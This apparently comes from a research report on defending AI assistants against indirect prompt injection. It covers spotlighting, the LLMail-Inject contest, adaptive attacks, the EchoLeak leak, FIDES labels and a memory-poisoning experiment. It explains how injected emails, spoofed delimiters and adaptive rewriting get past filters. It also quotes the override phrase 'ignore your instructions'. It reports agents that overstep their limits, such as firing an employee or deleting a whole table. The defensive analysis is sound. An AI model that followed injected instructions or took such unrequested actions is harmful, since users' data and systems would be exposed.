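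Microsoft published the draft days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the risks AI companies were taking. In an interview for *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), Suleyman called on AI companies to disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties". Anthropic had just committed to giving independent evaluators permanent access inside the company. Suleyman said such arrangements still faced obstacles, including finding a neutral evaluator and agreeing on what the work would involve. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact with other companies.

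The code also covers only the models Microsoft builds itself. Many people use the company's AI through Copilot products that run on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI decides how to train those models. The version of Word's Copilot that Måløy attacked is one of these products.

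## Spotlighting and tests of it as a prompt-injection defense

Safety training like Phi-3's teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it gives little protection against indirect prompt injection, because the hidden request often looks harmless. A bank's customer may reasonably ask an assistant to transfer fifty dollars, but the same sentence in a stranger's email is an attack. To distinguish them, a model needs the source of each piece of text, but it receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

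Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The method changes untrusted text before the model reads it, to help the model tell it apart from trusted text. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the changed text. Spotlighting requires no retraining, so developers can use it with a model they can reach only through an API.

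### Three ways to mark a sentence

The paper describes three versions of Spotlighting, which would change a harmless sentence as follows.

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | `The meeting moved to Tuesday.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The meeting moved to Tuesday.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^meeting^moved^to^Tuesday.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgbW92ZWQgdG8gVHVlc2RheS4=` |

Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text, and datamarking replaces its spaces with a symbol. Encoding converts the whole text to another format, here base64, a standard way to write data using only letters, digits and a few symbols.

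A border marks only the two ends of a document. If an attacker hides an instruction in the middle, nothing near it shows that it belongs to the document. An attacker who knows the closing symbol can also write that symbol into the document, so that the text after it seems to come from the developer. Datamarking and encoding make every part of the document look different from the developer's instructions.

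Datamarking would leave text without spaces unmarked, so Hines and colleagues recommend inserting marks at random points between tokens. They also assume that attackers will eventually see the system prompt, so they suggest using a new random mark for each request. If the mark consists of five symbols chosen from a set of 20, an attacker has a one in 3.2 million chance (1/20^5) of guessing it.

The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could write an instruction in ROT13, and the defense would turn it into plain English. Base64 avoids this problem because an attacker would find it very hard to write text that becomes a readable instruction when encoded. The paper calls Base64 a one-way transformation, which isn't quite right because anyone can decode it.

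### The 2024 experiment

Hines and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, mainly on summarizing documents and answering questions about them. They generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to forget its instructions and reply only with a certain keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the reply completely, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack.

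Without a defense, the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50–60% of the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, but adding delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions, and encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8%. With datamarking, the rate on questions was 1.0% for GPT-4 and zero for text-davinci-003.

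The paper's best-known claim is that Spotlighting reduced attack success from above 50% to below 2%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, only encoding achieved this, and it greatly lowered the model's scores on four standard language tests, which covered reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, word meanings and the sentiment of film reviews. Datamarking did not lower those scores. GPT-4 did about as well with encoded text as with plain text on most of the tests.

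A model that receives base64 has to decode the text while doing the task, without running a decoding program. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes decoded the text wrongly or invented content. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and at least datamarking for the rest. They advise against delimiting because it is easy to get around. The largest reduction for GPT-3.5 Turbo came from encoding, which they advise against for that model. Some of that reduction may have occurred because the model could not read the documents properly and so did not understand the attacks in them.

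The researchers say they do not clearly understand why Spotlighting works. They compare Spotlighting to early telephone networks, which sent control signals along the same line as voices but at different frequencies. This kept ordinary speech from triggering control signals, but it did not stop "phone phreaks", who generated the right tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel, but there is no straightforward way to do this with current language models.

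### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The attacks in the 1,000 documents stayed the same whatever the defense did. Like the reused red team prompts in the Phi-3 tests, they can make a weak defense look strong. For example, a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore your instructions" would get a perfect score if every attack used that phrase, but it would miss attacks worded differently.

An adaptive attacker knows how the defense works and revises the attack after seeing each result. Real attackers can often do this because they can buy access to the same product and practice on their own account. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows a system's design, so that its security does not depend on keeping the design secret.

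Hines and colleagues recognized the danger of fixed tests when they evaluated a different defense, which showed GPT-3.5 Turbo a few examples of injections and correct responses. This reduced the attack success rate to below 5%, but they distrusted the result because the examples and the test attacks both came from the same limited knowledge of how people attack models. They expected Spotlighting to generalize better because it doesn't depend on recognizing particular attacks. They discuss how an attacker might adapt to each version of Spotlighting but report no test against attackers who did.

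### The LLMail-Inject contest

Microsoft ran such a test from December 2024 to April 2025, with a break between two phases. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, including 208,095 different emails. The organizers, most of them from Microsoft, and members of prize-winning teams co-wrote the paper.

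Each participant wrote an email to an imaginary user, who then asked the assistant an ordinary question. The participant won if the assistant obeyed the email and sent a specified message to a specified address. At the first of four levels, the user asked for a summary of two emails, one of them the participant's. At the fourth, the user asked about a budget and the assistant searched the mailbox for relevant emails. The participant's email had to appear in the search results and make the assistant send a profit forecast from another email.

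The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with one of these defenses:

- Spotlighting, in a version that combined delimiters with datamarking.
- Prompt Shields, a classifier trained to recognize injections from their text.
- TaskTracker, a detector that examines a model's internal computations.
- A language model with instructions to judge whether the emails contained an injection, which is similar in principle to AI Watchdog.
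- All of these together, so that an attack had to get past every one.

Several of the same researchers developed TaskTracker, described in *Get my drift?* (2024). It records a model's internal representations after the model reads the user's request and again after it also reads the outside text. An ordinary document should leave the model's task unchanged, while an injected instruction may add a new one. A probe, like the one in the Crescendo study, learns to distinguish these cases by the difference between the two sets of representations.

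The organizers told participants how the defenses worked and gave them feedback on each attempt, including whether a detector had caught the email. They kept the exact marks, the system prompt and the name of the mail tool secret. This setup is fairly realistic, since Microsoft has published its methods but a real attacker might not know a product's settings.

### Results by defense

Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the first phase succeeded. But attackers can keep trying, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the share of teams that eventually beat each defense. The first column below gives this share for the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini. The second gives the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success, among teams that succeeded, across all four levels. For the third, the researchers ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant use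 its mail tool.

| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Attacks detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported | does not detect attacks |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3 version in the last column) | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| Language-model judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 16.6% | not reported | 99.8% |

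In the contest, more than half of the teams that attacked the Spotlighting version succeeded, although the same kind of defense had kept the attack success rate in single digits in 2024. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a team could try hundreds of times, while each document in the 2024 tests was tried only once. The contest also had no undefended assistant, so we can't tell how many more teams would have succeeded without Spotlighting. But a developer who had read only the 2024 paper would probably not have expected most teams to succeed.

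Spotlighting seemed almost unbeatable with Phi-3 at every level except the first. Abdelnabi and colleagues don't treat this as a success, because the model may simply have failed to process the complicated formatting in a long input. They consider GPT-4o-mini the more realistic test.

Prompt Shields did worst, probably because it has to judge an email by its text. Many successful attacks read like ordinary messages between colleagues, and real business emails are full of instructions. Attackers also improved between phases. An updated version of Prompt Shields detected 68% of first-phase attacks but only 49% of second-phase attacks, while the language-model judge's detection rate fell only from 99.4% to 96.5%.

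Prompt Shields' low false-alarm rate partly makes up for the attacks it missed. At the contest's settings, it flagged none of 1,000 real emails from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The judge flagged 5% and the combined detectors 10%, a rate few offices would tolerate. A more sensitive setting for Prompt Shields might have caught more attacks with a false-alarm rate similar to the others'. Running a language model on every email is also more expensive than running a small classifier.

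In the second phase, no one beat the combined defenses with GPT-4o-mini, which is the study's best evidence that layering defenses helps. However, the organizers had introduced newer detectors, a stricter judge, more careful system prompts and a blocklist of earlier attacks all at once, so nobody knows which mattered most. The phase also lasted only five weeks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the collected emails against newer models as a fixed test. The emails succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. On earlier agent benchmarks, most of which reuse a few attack templates, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. A low success rate on such a benchmark may therefore depend as much on the attacks as on the model.

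### Adaptive attacks on twelve defenses

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published a broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

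To test Spotlighting, the researchers had a language model write an injection, gave it the result and a score, and let it revise the text, up to 800 times per task. This adaptive attack was not fundamentally new. They used 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle messages, travel bookings and office work. AgentDojo also includes a set of fixed attacks. According to the researchers' summary, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Results for individual models varied more.

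| Model | Fixed attack, no defense | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defense | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped against either fixed or adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacker typically needed 14 attempts to find a successful injection, compared to 13 without any defense.

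GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the figure of more than 95%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses of this kind add no robustness, but a drop from 75% to 47% on 80 tasks is probably too large to be chance. They expect a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini. That seems likely, since they ran only one search per task and the results varied a lot between runs. Even so, making attacks take more effort has some value, especially when the defense itself takes so little.

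With Spotlighting, Llama 3.3 completed 39% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 57%, while the other three models lost at most about five percentage points. The 2024 finding that datamarking does not harm performance came from short language tests and may not apply to other versions of Spotlighting or to agents that use tools.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, even though they didn't know which defense they faced, as participants in LLMail-Inject did. On four of the six models tested, a larger share of attempts succeeded with Spotlighting than without it. The comparison used a single task and participants varied in skill and effort, so it does not show that Spotlighting makes models less safe.

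Nasr and colleagues describe the delimiter version of spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against, and don't directly test datamarking or encoding. This is the biggest limitation of their study for judging Microsoft's method. But better marks might not be enough, because many of the study's successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own task. A model may correctly identify a sentence as coming from a document and still treat it as useful information about how to do the user's task.

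Nasr and colleagues also tested alternatives to spotlighting. They broke StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, in every case they tested. Hines and colleagues had called StruQ an exciting step toward separate channels in 2024. Nasr and colleagues did not test Prompt Shields or TaskTracker, but their attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four other commercial or open detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. They still recommend using detectors as one part of a defense, because detectors can stop less sophisticated attackers.

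### Spotlighting as a product

Microsoft announced Prompt Shields in March 2024, the same month as the Spotlighting paper. Prompt Shields extended an existing jailbreak detector to cover indirect injection, according to *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* by Zarfati (2024), one of Spotlighting's inventors. It left preview that September, according to Shao (2024) in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*.

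The filter scans users' messages for attempts to override the rules, including role-play, encoded requests and made-up conversations. It also checks documents and tool results for hidden commands, such as ones to steal data, commit fraud or spread malware. Customers can set the filter to block what it detects or only label it.

Microsoft announced Spotlighting as an addition to Prompt Shields at its Build conference in 2025. As of June 2026, it was still a preview and off by default, according to Microsoft's documentation. The product uses base64 encoding, as the paper recommended for capable models. Encoded text uses more tokens, which can raise costs or push a long document over the model's input limit. The model's responses also occasionally mention that a document was in base64, which could confuse users who don't know about the encoding.

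When Microsoft announced the preview, it repeated the reduction from over 50% to below 2% without mentioning that the figure comes from one simple attack on models from 2023. It also told developers that Spotlighting can detect and block malicious instructions. The documentation describes a method that only changes the text and leaves the model to handle it, so any detection must come from the rest of Prompt Shields.

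Neither LLMail-Inject nor Nasr and colleagues tested the encoding version of spotlighting that Microsoft sells. It may well be harder to beat than the other versions because an attacker cannot imitate the surrounding format as easily, but it does nothing to stop the model from following instructions in the text it decodes. Microsoft could settle the question by testing the product with adaptive attacks on current models, with and without encoding, and publishing the results.

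Until then, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the announcement. Spotlighting can make crude, mass-produced injections less likely to work, though the benefit varies by model. It may also prevent accidents in which an assistant acts on a sentence meant for a human reader, such as a request in an email to forward a file. Hines and colleagues describe such accidents as a real problem, but their test documents contained only deliberate attacks.

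Microsoft's security advice is more cautious than its product announcement. *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to combine Spotlighting and Prompt Shields with limits on what an agent is allowed to do.

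## Limiting what an injected agent can do

Microsoft advises developers not to rely on filters alone, and EchoLeak, a flaw in its own Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why. By sending one email, an outsider could get Copilot to leak company data without the recipient clicking on anything. The security research group Aim Labs found the flaw and published it in June 2025, calling it the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

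Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching a user's mail and files and adding what it finds to the model's input. If the search turned up the attacker's email, its hidden instructions reached the model alongside private data. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack chained several bypasses. It evaded Microsoft's injection classifier and the software that redacts links from Copilot's answers.

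Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, blames the vulnerability on a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it High, with a score of 7.5, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalog. Unlike the database, Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

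Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, Information Security Buzz reported. Microsoft says no attacker used the flaw to reach sensitive customer data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no exploitation three days after publication. However, Copilot is a hosted service, so outsiders cannot search its logs for earlier attacks.

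Microsoft's classifier may well have stopped most injections, but persistent attackers can get past such filters, as they did in the LLMail-Inject contest. A company that must prevent every leak therefore needs protection that works when the classifier misses an attack.

### Blocking the ways out

In July 2025, Microsoft explained in an MSRC post how it tries to prevent a successful injection from doing damage. It compared this approach to operating system features that make memory errors harder to exploit, even undiscovered ones.

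The post divides defenses into probabilistic ones, such as Spotlighting, and deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack. Never loading images from unapproved servers is a deterministic defense against one kind of leak. Without such a rule, an injected model can write an image address that contains private data, and the user's browser will send the data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique and took similar steps against others, such as some untrusted links.

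Permissions can also be deterministic. An assistant usually has the same access as its user, but a company can put sensitivity labels on files and stop Copilot from summarizing the labeled ones. When Microsoft cannot adequately detect or block an attack, it relies on the user's consent.

A deterministic rule behaves the same way every time, but its guarantee extends only to the cases it covers. EchoLeak, for example, got around link redaction as well as the classifier. Some ways of leaking data are also hard to block. If an attacker can see whether an agent used a certain tool, an injection could leak one bit of information by controlling whether the agent uses it.

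People also get tired of giving consent. Microsoft acknowledges in its June 2026 article *Information-flow control* that asking a person to approve every important action scales poorly and makes people less vigilant. Someone who has approved 50 harmless emails may not read the 51st carefully.

### Why the NCSC expects the problem to last

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also favors deterministic limits. David C argues in a December 2025 NCSC post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. SQL injection, an attack on databases, became rare on websites because developers could separate commands from data. Training a language model and marking data can make the model treat data differently from instructions, but the underlying technology has no such distinction.

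David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be unsuitable.

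This is a prediction about current models, and a future design might separate instructions from data. But the evidence so far supports the prediction. Nasr and colleagues broke even defenses that train models to make this separation.

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The principle came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not let a stranger send mail from an employee's account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to send mail freely from that account.

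### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system built by Microsoft researchers that works much like this. Information-flow control, which dates back to the 1970s, labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. FIDES applies it to the loop in which an agent calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step.

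Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted, or as untrusted if an attacker could have written it. The confidentiality label either marks the data as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Trusted text combined with untrusted text becomes untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who could read both sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla can read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev can read another, then a summary of both has the label

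{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

FIDES assumes that everything in the model's context, meaning all the text the model has received so far, may have affected its answer. It does not try to work out which sentences did. This assumption is often too cautious, but it means an attacker cannot remove a label with clever wording.

Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows an important action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. Another allows an agent to send data only to people who already have permission to read it. A developer can require both policies for a sensitive tool, or accept either policy for a tool that sends messages.

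### An outside email and a private file

Suppose an employee asks an agent to deal with the morning's email. One message from an outsider contains a hidden instruction to send back the company's salary file. Only the employee and the payroll manager may read that file. The agent's mail tool accepts a message if the context is trusted or every recipient may read the contents.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context |
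|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The agent reads the email | Untrusted | Employee and outsider |
| The agent opens the salary file | Untrusted | Employee only |
| The agent tries to send the file to the outsider | Untrusted | Employee only |

By the third step, the model has obeyed the attacker, and FIDES allows it to open the file because reading alone does no harm here. At the fourth step, the context is untrusted and the outsider is not on the list of readers, so the software blocks the message or asks the employee to approve it. It can do this without recognizing the email as an attack.

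If the agent had not yet read any outside text when the employee asked it to send the file to the outsider, the context would have been trusted and the agent could have sent the file. The policy allows this on the assumption that the employee meant to share it. An injected request to send a public brochure would also succeed, because anyone may read the brochure.

The rules can also prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft, Priya sends Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see the figures yet, emails Alex to ask about them. An agent that answers Alex's mail could reveal the figures to Marco without anyone attacking it. The labels prevent this because only Alex may read both emails.

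### Keeping the agent useful

With these rules alone, reading a single outside email would prevent an agent from taking many actions for the rest of its task. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the main model by storing it in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.

If a user asks for three emails to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague, the main model calls a second, isolated model, which reads the emails but has no tools. The isolated model's summary goes into another variable, which the main model sends to the colleague. A hidden instruction in the emails could still spoil the summary, but it could not change who receives it. Willison had proposed this arrangement, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023.

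Some tasks require the main model to learn something from the untrusted text. For example, to decide whether to create a calendar entry, it has to know if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, so the email can influence the decision by only one bit. A developer might allow an agent to create calendar entries on that basis, but probably not to make bank transfers, since one wrong answer could be enough to send the money.

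If a yes-or-no answer is not enough, the main model can open the variable and read the text itself. The context then becomes untrusted, and the policies restrict what the agent can do next.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Nasr and colleagues later used against Spotlighting. The tests combined 97 ordinary tasks with 36 attacker goals and mostly used GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 injections succeeded. With the best probabilistic defense in the test, which prompts the model at the start to discard tools it won't need, 20 succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policies were switched off and none when they were on.

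Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against the full version of FIDES, but the researchers removed them after reading the results by hand. Across the defenses, they excluded attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successes although the policy blocked the final action, and attacks that only did things the policies allow. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though attackers may still have got some of what they wanted through allowed actions.

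The labels also fit the test unusually well, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labeling its own data would have to guess where attacks would arrive. But the policies don't depend on an attack's wording, so rewriting an injection hundreds of times, which defeated Spotlighting, should not help an attacker if the data is labeled correctly.

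Agents completed considerably fewer tasks with this security in place. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

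With GPT-4o, the average across the four environments fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, though Costa and colleagues describe the loss as modest. FIDES did better than simply adding policies to an ordinary agent, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

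A better model cannot recover every lost task, because the policies forbid some of them. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. FIDES cannot distinguish a genuine bill from an attacker's fake. In the banking and Slack environments, more than 40% of the tasks depended on the content of the data in this way.

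In a follow-up from Microsoft, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. Commercial agents often ask a person to approve risky actions, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action follows the policy. The researchers therefore measure TCR@k, the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task. Earlier studies had compared TCR@0 for protected agents with TCR@∞ for unprotected ones, which in effect had unlimited approvals.

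By this measure, even a basic version of information-flow control reduced approvals on AgentDojo by up to a factor of 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, an agent that takes the policies into account when planning. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals. On WASP, an agent benchmark whose tasks never depend on untrusted content, it needed no approvals.

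Prudentia can also ask a user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. But a user who vouches for an email containing invisible text also approves the instructions hidden in it. The tests counted approvals in tasks without attacks and treated them as granted, so they don't measure how often people would catch a malicious request.

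### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might change a document's label from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier has checked it, but they warn against weakening the guarantee too much this way. If an attack evaded the classifier, as EchoLeak evaded one, the document containing it would be labeled trusted and the policies would not block it.

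Default settings matter for the same reason. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the software treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label them. If a developer forgot to label a mail tool's results, the agent would treat every email as trusted, including an attacker's. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers added labels.

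Simple labels can also be wrong. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label content from public code repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This would stop an attack in which a stranger's comment on a public project makes a coding agent reveal private code. But people often copy outside text into private projects, and the policy would then treat that text as trusted.

Even with perfect labels, FIDES controls only direct flows of data. Its formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, does not cover what an observer can infer from the order or duration of an agent's actions. For example, an agent might post a public reminder only if a secret merger is going ahead, which could reveal the merger even if the reminder contained no secret text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost any public action after an agent has read something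 secret.

Misleading text is probably a bigger problem in everyday use. An attacker's email could make the isolated model write a false summary, and the policies would not stop the user from reading it. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default. If a manager orders a payment after reading a false summary, the order comes from a trusted user. The Word worm that halved financial figures changed text, so labels would help against it only if the policy treated writing to a document as an important action.

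Microsoft's own demonstration has a similar gap. It uses an agent that reads bug reports from the public and can post replies. The policy stops the agent from posting private information, but an injected instruction could still make it post something false. A developer could prevent this by blocking all replies after the agent reads untrusted text, but then the agent could not answer bug reports without approval.

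The policies also do not check whether the agent's reasoning is sound. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent had to change a user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The context stayed trusted because the agent had skipped the untrusted description, so the policy allowed the change.

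### Flaws in the tools themselves

FIDES also relies on an agent's tools working as intended, but they do not always do so. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Either flaw could let an attacker use prompt injection to run programs on the computer hosting the agent. Microsoft had fixed both before publishing the details.

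The first flaw was in a search function. The model supplied a search term, such as the name of a city, and the framework inserted it into program code without making it safe. The developers had foreseen the danger and added a list of forbidden operations, but Microsoft's researchers found a way around it. The fix relies mainly on a list of permitted operations, which is safer because the software rejects anything the developers did not think of. David C warns of a similar weakness in filters that look for known attack phrases.

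The second flaw involved a helper function that copied files out of a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code. The developers had accidentally made this function available to the model, so an injected instruction could make the model copy a harmful program onto the host computer. Microsoft removed the model's access to the function and added a check on where developers' own code may save files.

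Labels might not have stopped the first attack, because a hotel search looks harmless and a developer would probably let an agent use it even after the agent had read untrusted text. Microsoft advises developers to treat anything a model passes to a tool as if an attacker had written it, because the model "is not a security boundary". The tool therefore has to check its input, as a website should check what visitors type into a form.

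In June, Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, its open-source interface for prototyping agents, that could let a single web page run code on the host computer. Microsoft's own researchers found the flaws, and they say they have found similar ones in other widely used frameworks.

Updating the software fixes such a flaw but does not show whether someone has already exploited it. For the Semantic Kernel flaws, Microsoft tells security teams to look for signs that an agent started unexpected programs or contacted unfamiliar servers before the update. If they find any, they should treat the whole computer as compromised and replace every password and access key the agent could reach.

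## The taxonomy of failures in AI agents

In April 2025, Bryan, Severi and colleagues, most of them on the AI Red Team, listed 27 ways AI agents can fail in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. They wanted to give engineers something to check designs against and testers a list of things to try before release. After using the list for a year, the team revised it in June 2026 and added seven types of failure.

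### How the team built the list

The team interviewed people outside Microsoft who were building agents, then worked through the results with groups across the company, including MSRC and Microsoft Research. It also attacked existing agents, read their code, reviewed their threat models and studied research on systems that nobody had built yet.

Bryan and colleagues call their taxonomy a failure mode and effects analysis, a method in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. They often also score how likely and severe each failure is. The taxonomy has no such scores, though Bryan and colleagues call indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure. In an interview for *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Bryan named four of the types as more immediate problems: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, bypass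 of human approval and memory poisoning.

The word "agent" can mean anything from a program that follows fixed steps when a user asks to a group of agents that react to events on their own. Bryan and colleagues therefore started from five abilities that most agents have at least some of: acting autonomously, observing their environment, changing it, remembering, and working with other agents. A developer whose agent has no memory does not need to consider memory poisoning.

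### Security or safety, new or existing

The taxonomy separates new failures from existing ones, as well as security failures from safety failures. New failures, such as those in the messages agents send each other, are unique to agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems, but agents make them more likely or more harmful.

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New | Six types. Example: an attacker adds an agent with the same name as a system's security agent, and the other agents send it their work. | Four types. Example: an agent that schedules meetings for a global company favors staff in the US, so people elsewhere get worse working hours. |
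| Existing | Ten types. Example: an employee adds praise to the feedback files that an agent uses for performance reviews. | Seven types. Example: a user wants to delete one record, and the agent deletes the whole table. |

None of the safety failures requires an attacker. In one scenario in the paper, a company hands its bookkeeping to an agent, the agent's supplier goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to prepare the accounts. In another, a laboratory agent makes a harmful substance while people are in the room. In a third, a vulnerable user falls in love with a personalized agent and grieves when an update resets its personality. These failures need very different remedies from those for prompt injection. For example, a filter would not help the company, but it could make sure that some of its staff can still prepare the accounts.

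The boundaries between categories are sometimes blurry. "Excessive agency" counts as a security failure, but the paper's example involves no attack. A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee. An agent that deletes a database's old entries to make room for new ones counts as a safety failure, although losing the data damages the system's integrity. The category for new failures is also somewhat broad. It includes a company's loss of knowledge, which Bryan and colleagues describe as a form of overreliance, already a familiar worry about chatbots. This matters little to a designer going through the list, but it would matter to anyone counting failures by category.

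### One email in an assistant's memory

The paper's only experiment shows how a single email can influence an agent long after the email arrives. The researchers built an email assistant on GPT-4o that could answer a message, ignore it or notify its owner. The assistant could also save facts to long-term memory, and it decided what to save and when to look something up.

The attacker's email, which arrived first, contained an instruction to forward certain correspondence to an outside address, and the assistant saved the instruction as if it were an ordinary fact about its job. The researchers then sent 30 harmless emails, ten for each of the three actions. The ten that needed an answer were all about the company's internal code, which was what the attacker wanted.

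The attack succeeded in four of those ten cases. In the other six, the assistant had answered without searching its memory. When the researchers changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to check its memory before replying, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%.

With only ten emails, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The explanation for the increase is still convincing, because the researchers could see why the failed attacks had failed. It is also uncomfortable for developers, many of whom would add the same instruction just to make an assistant more helpful. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so tests of its ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem.

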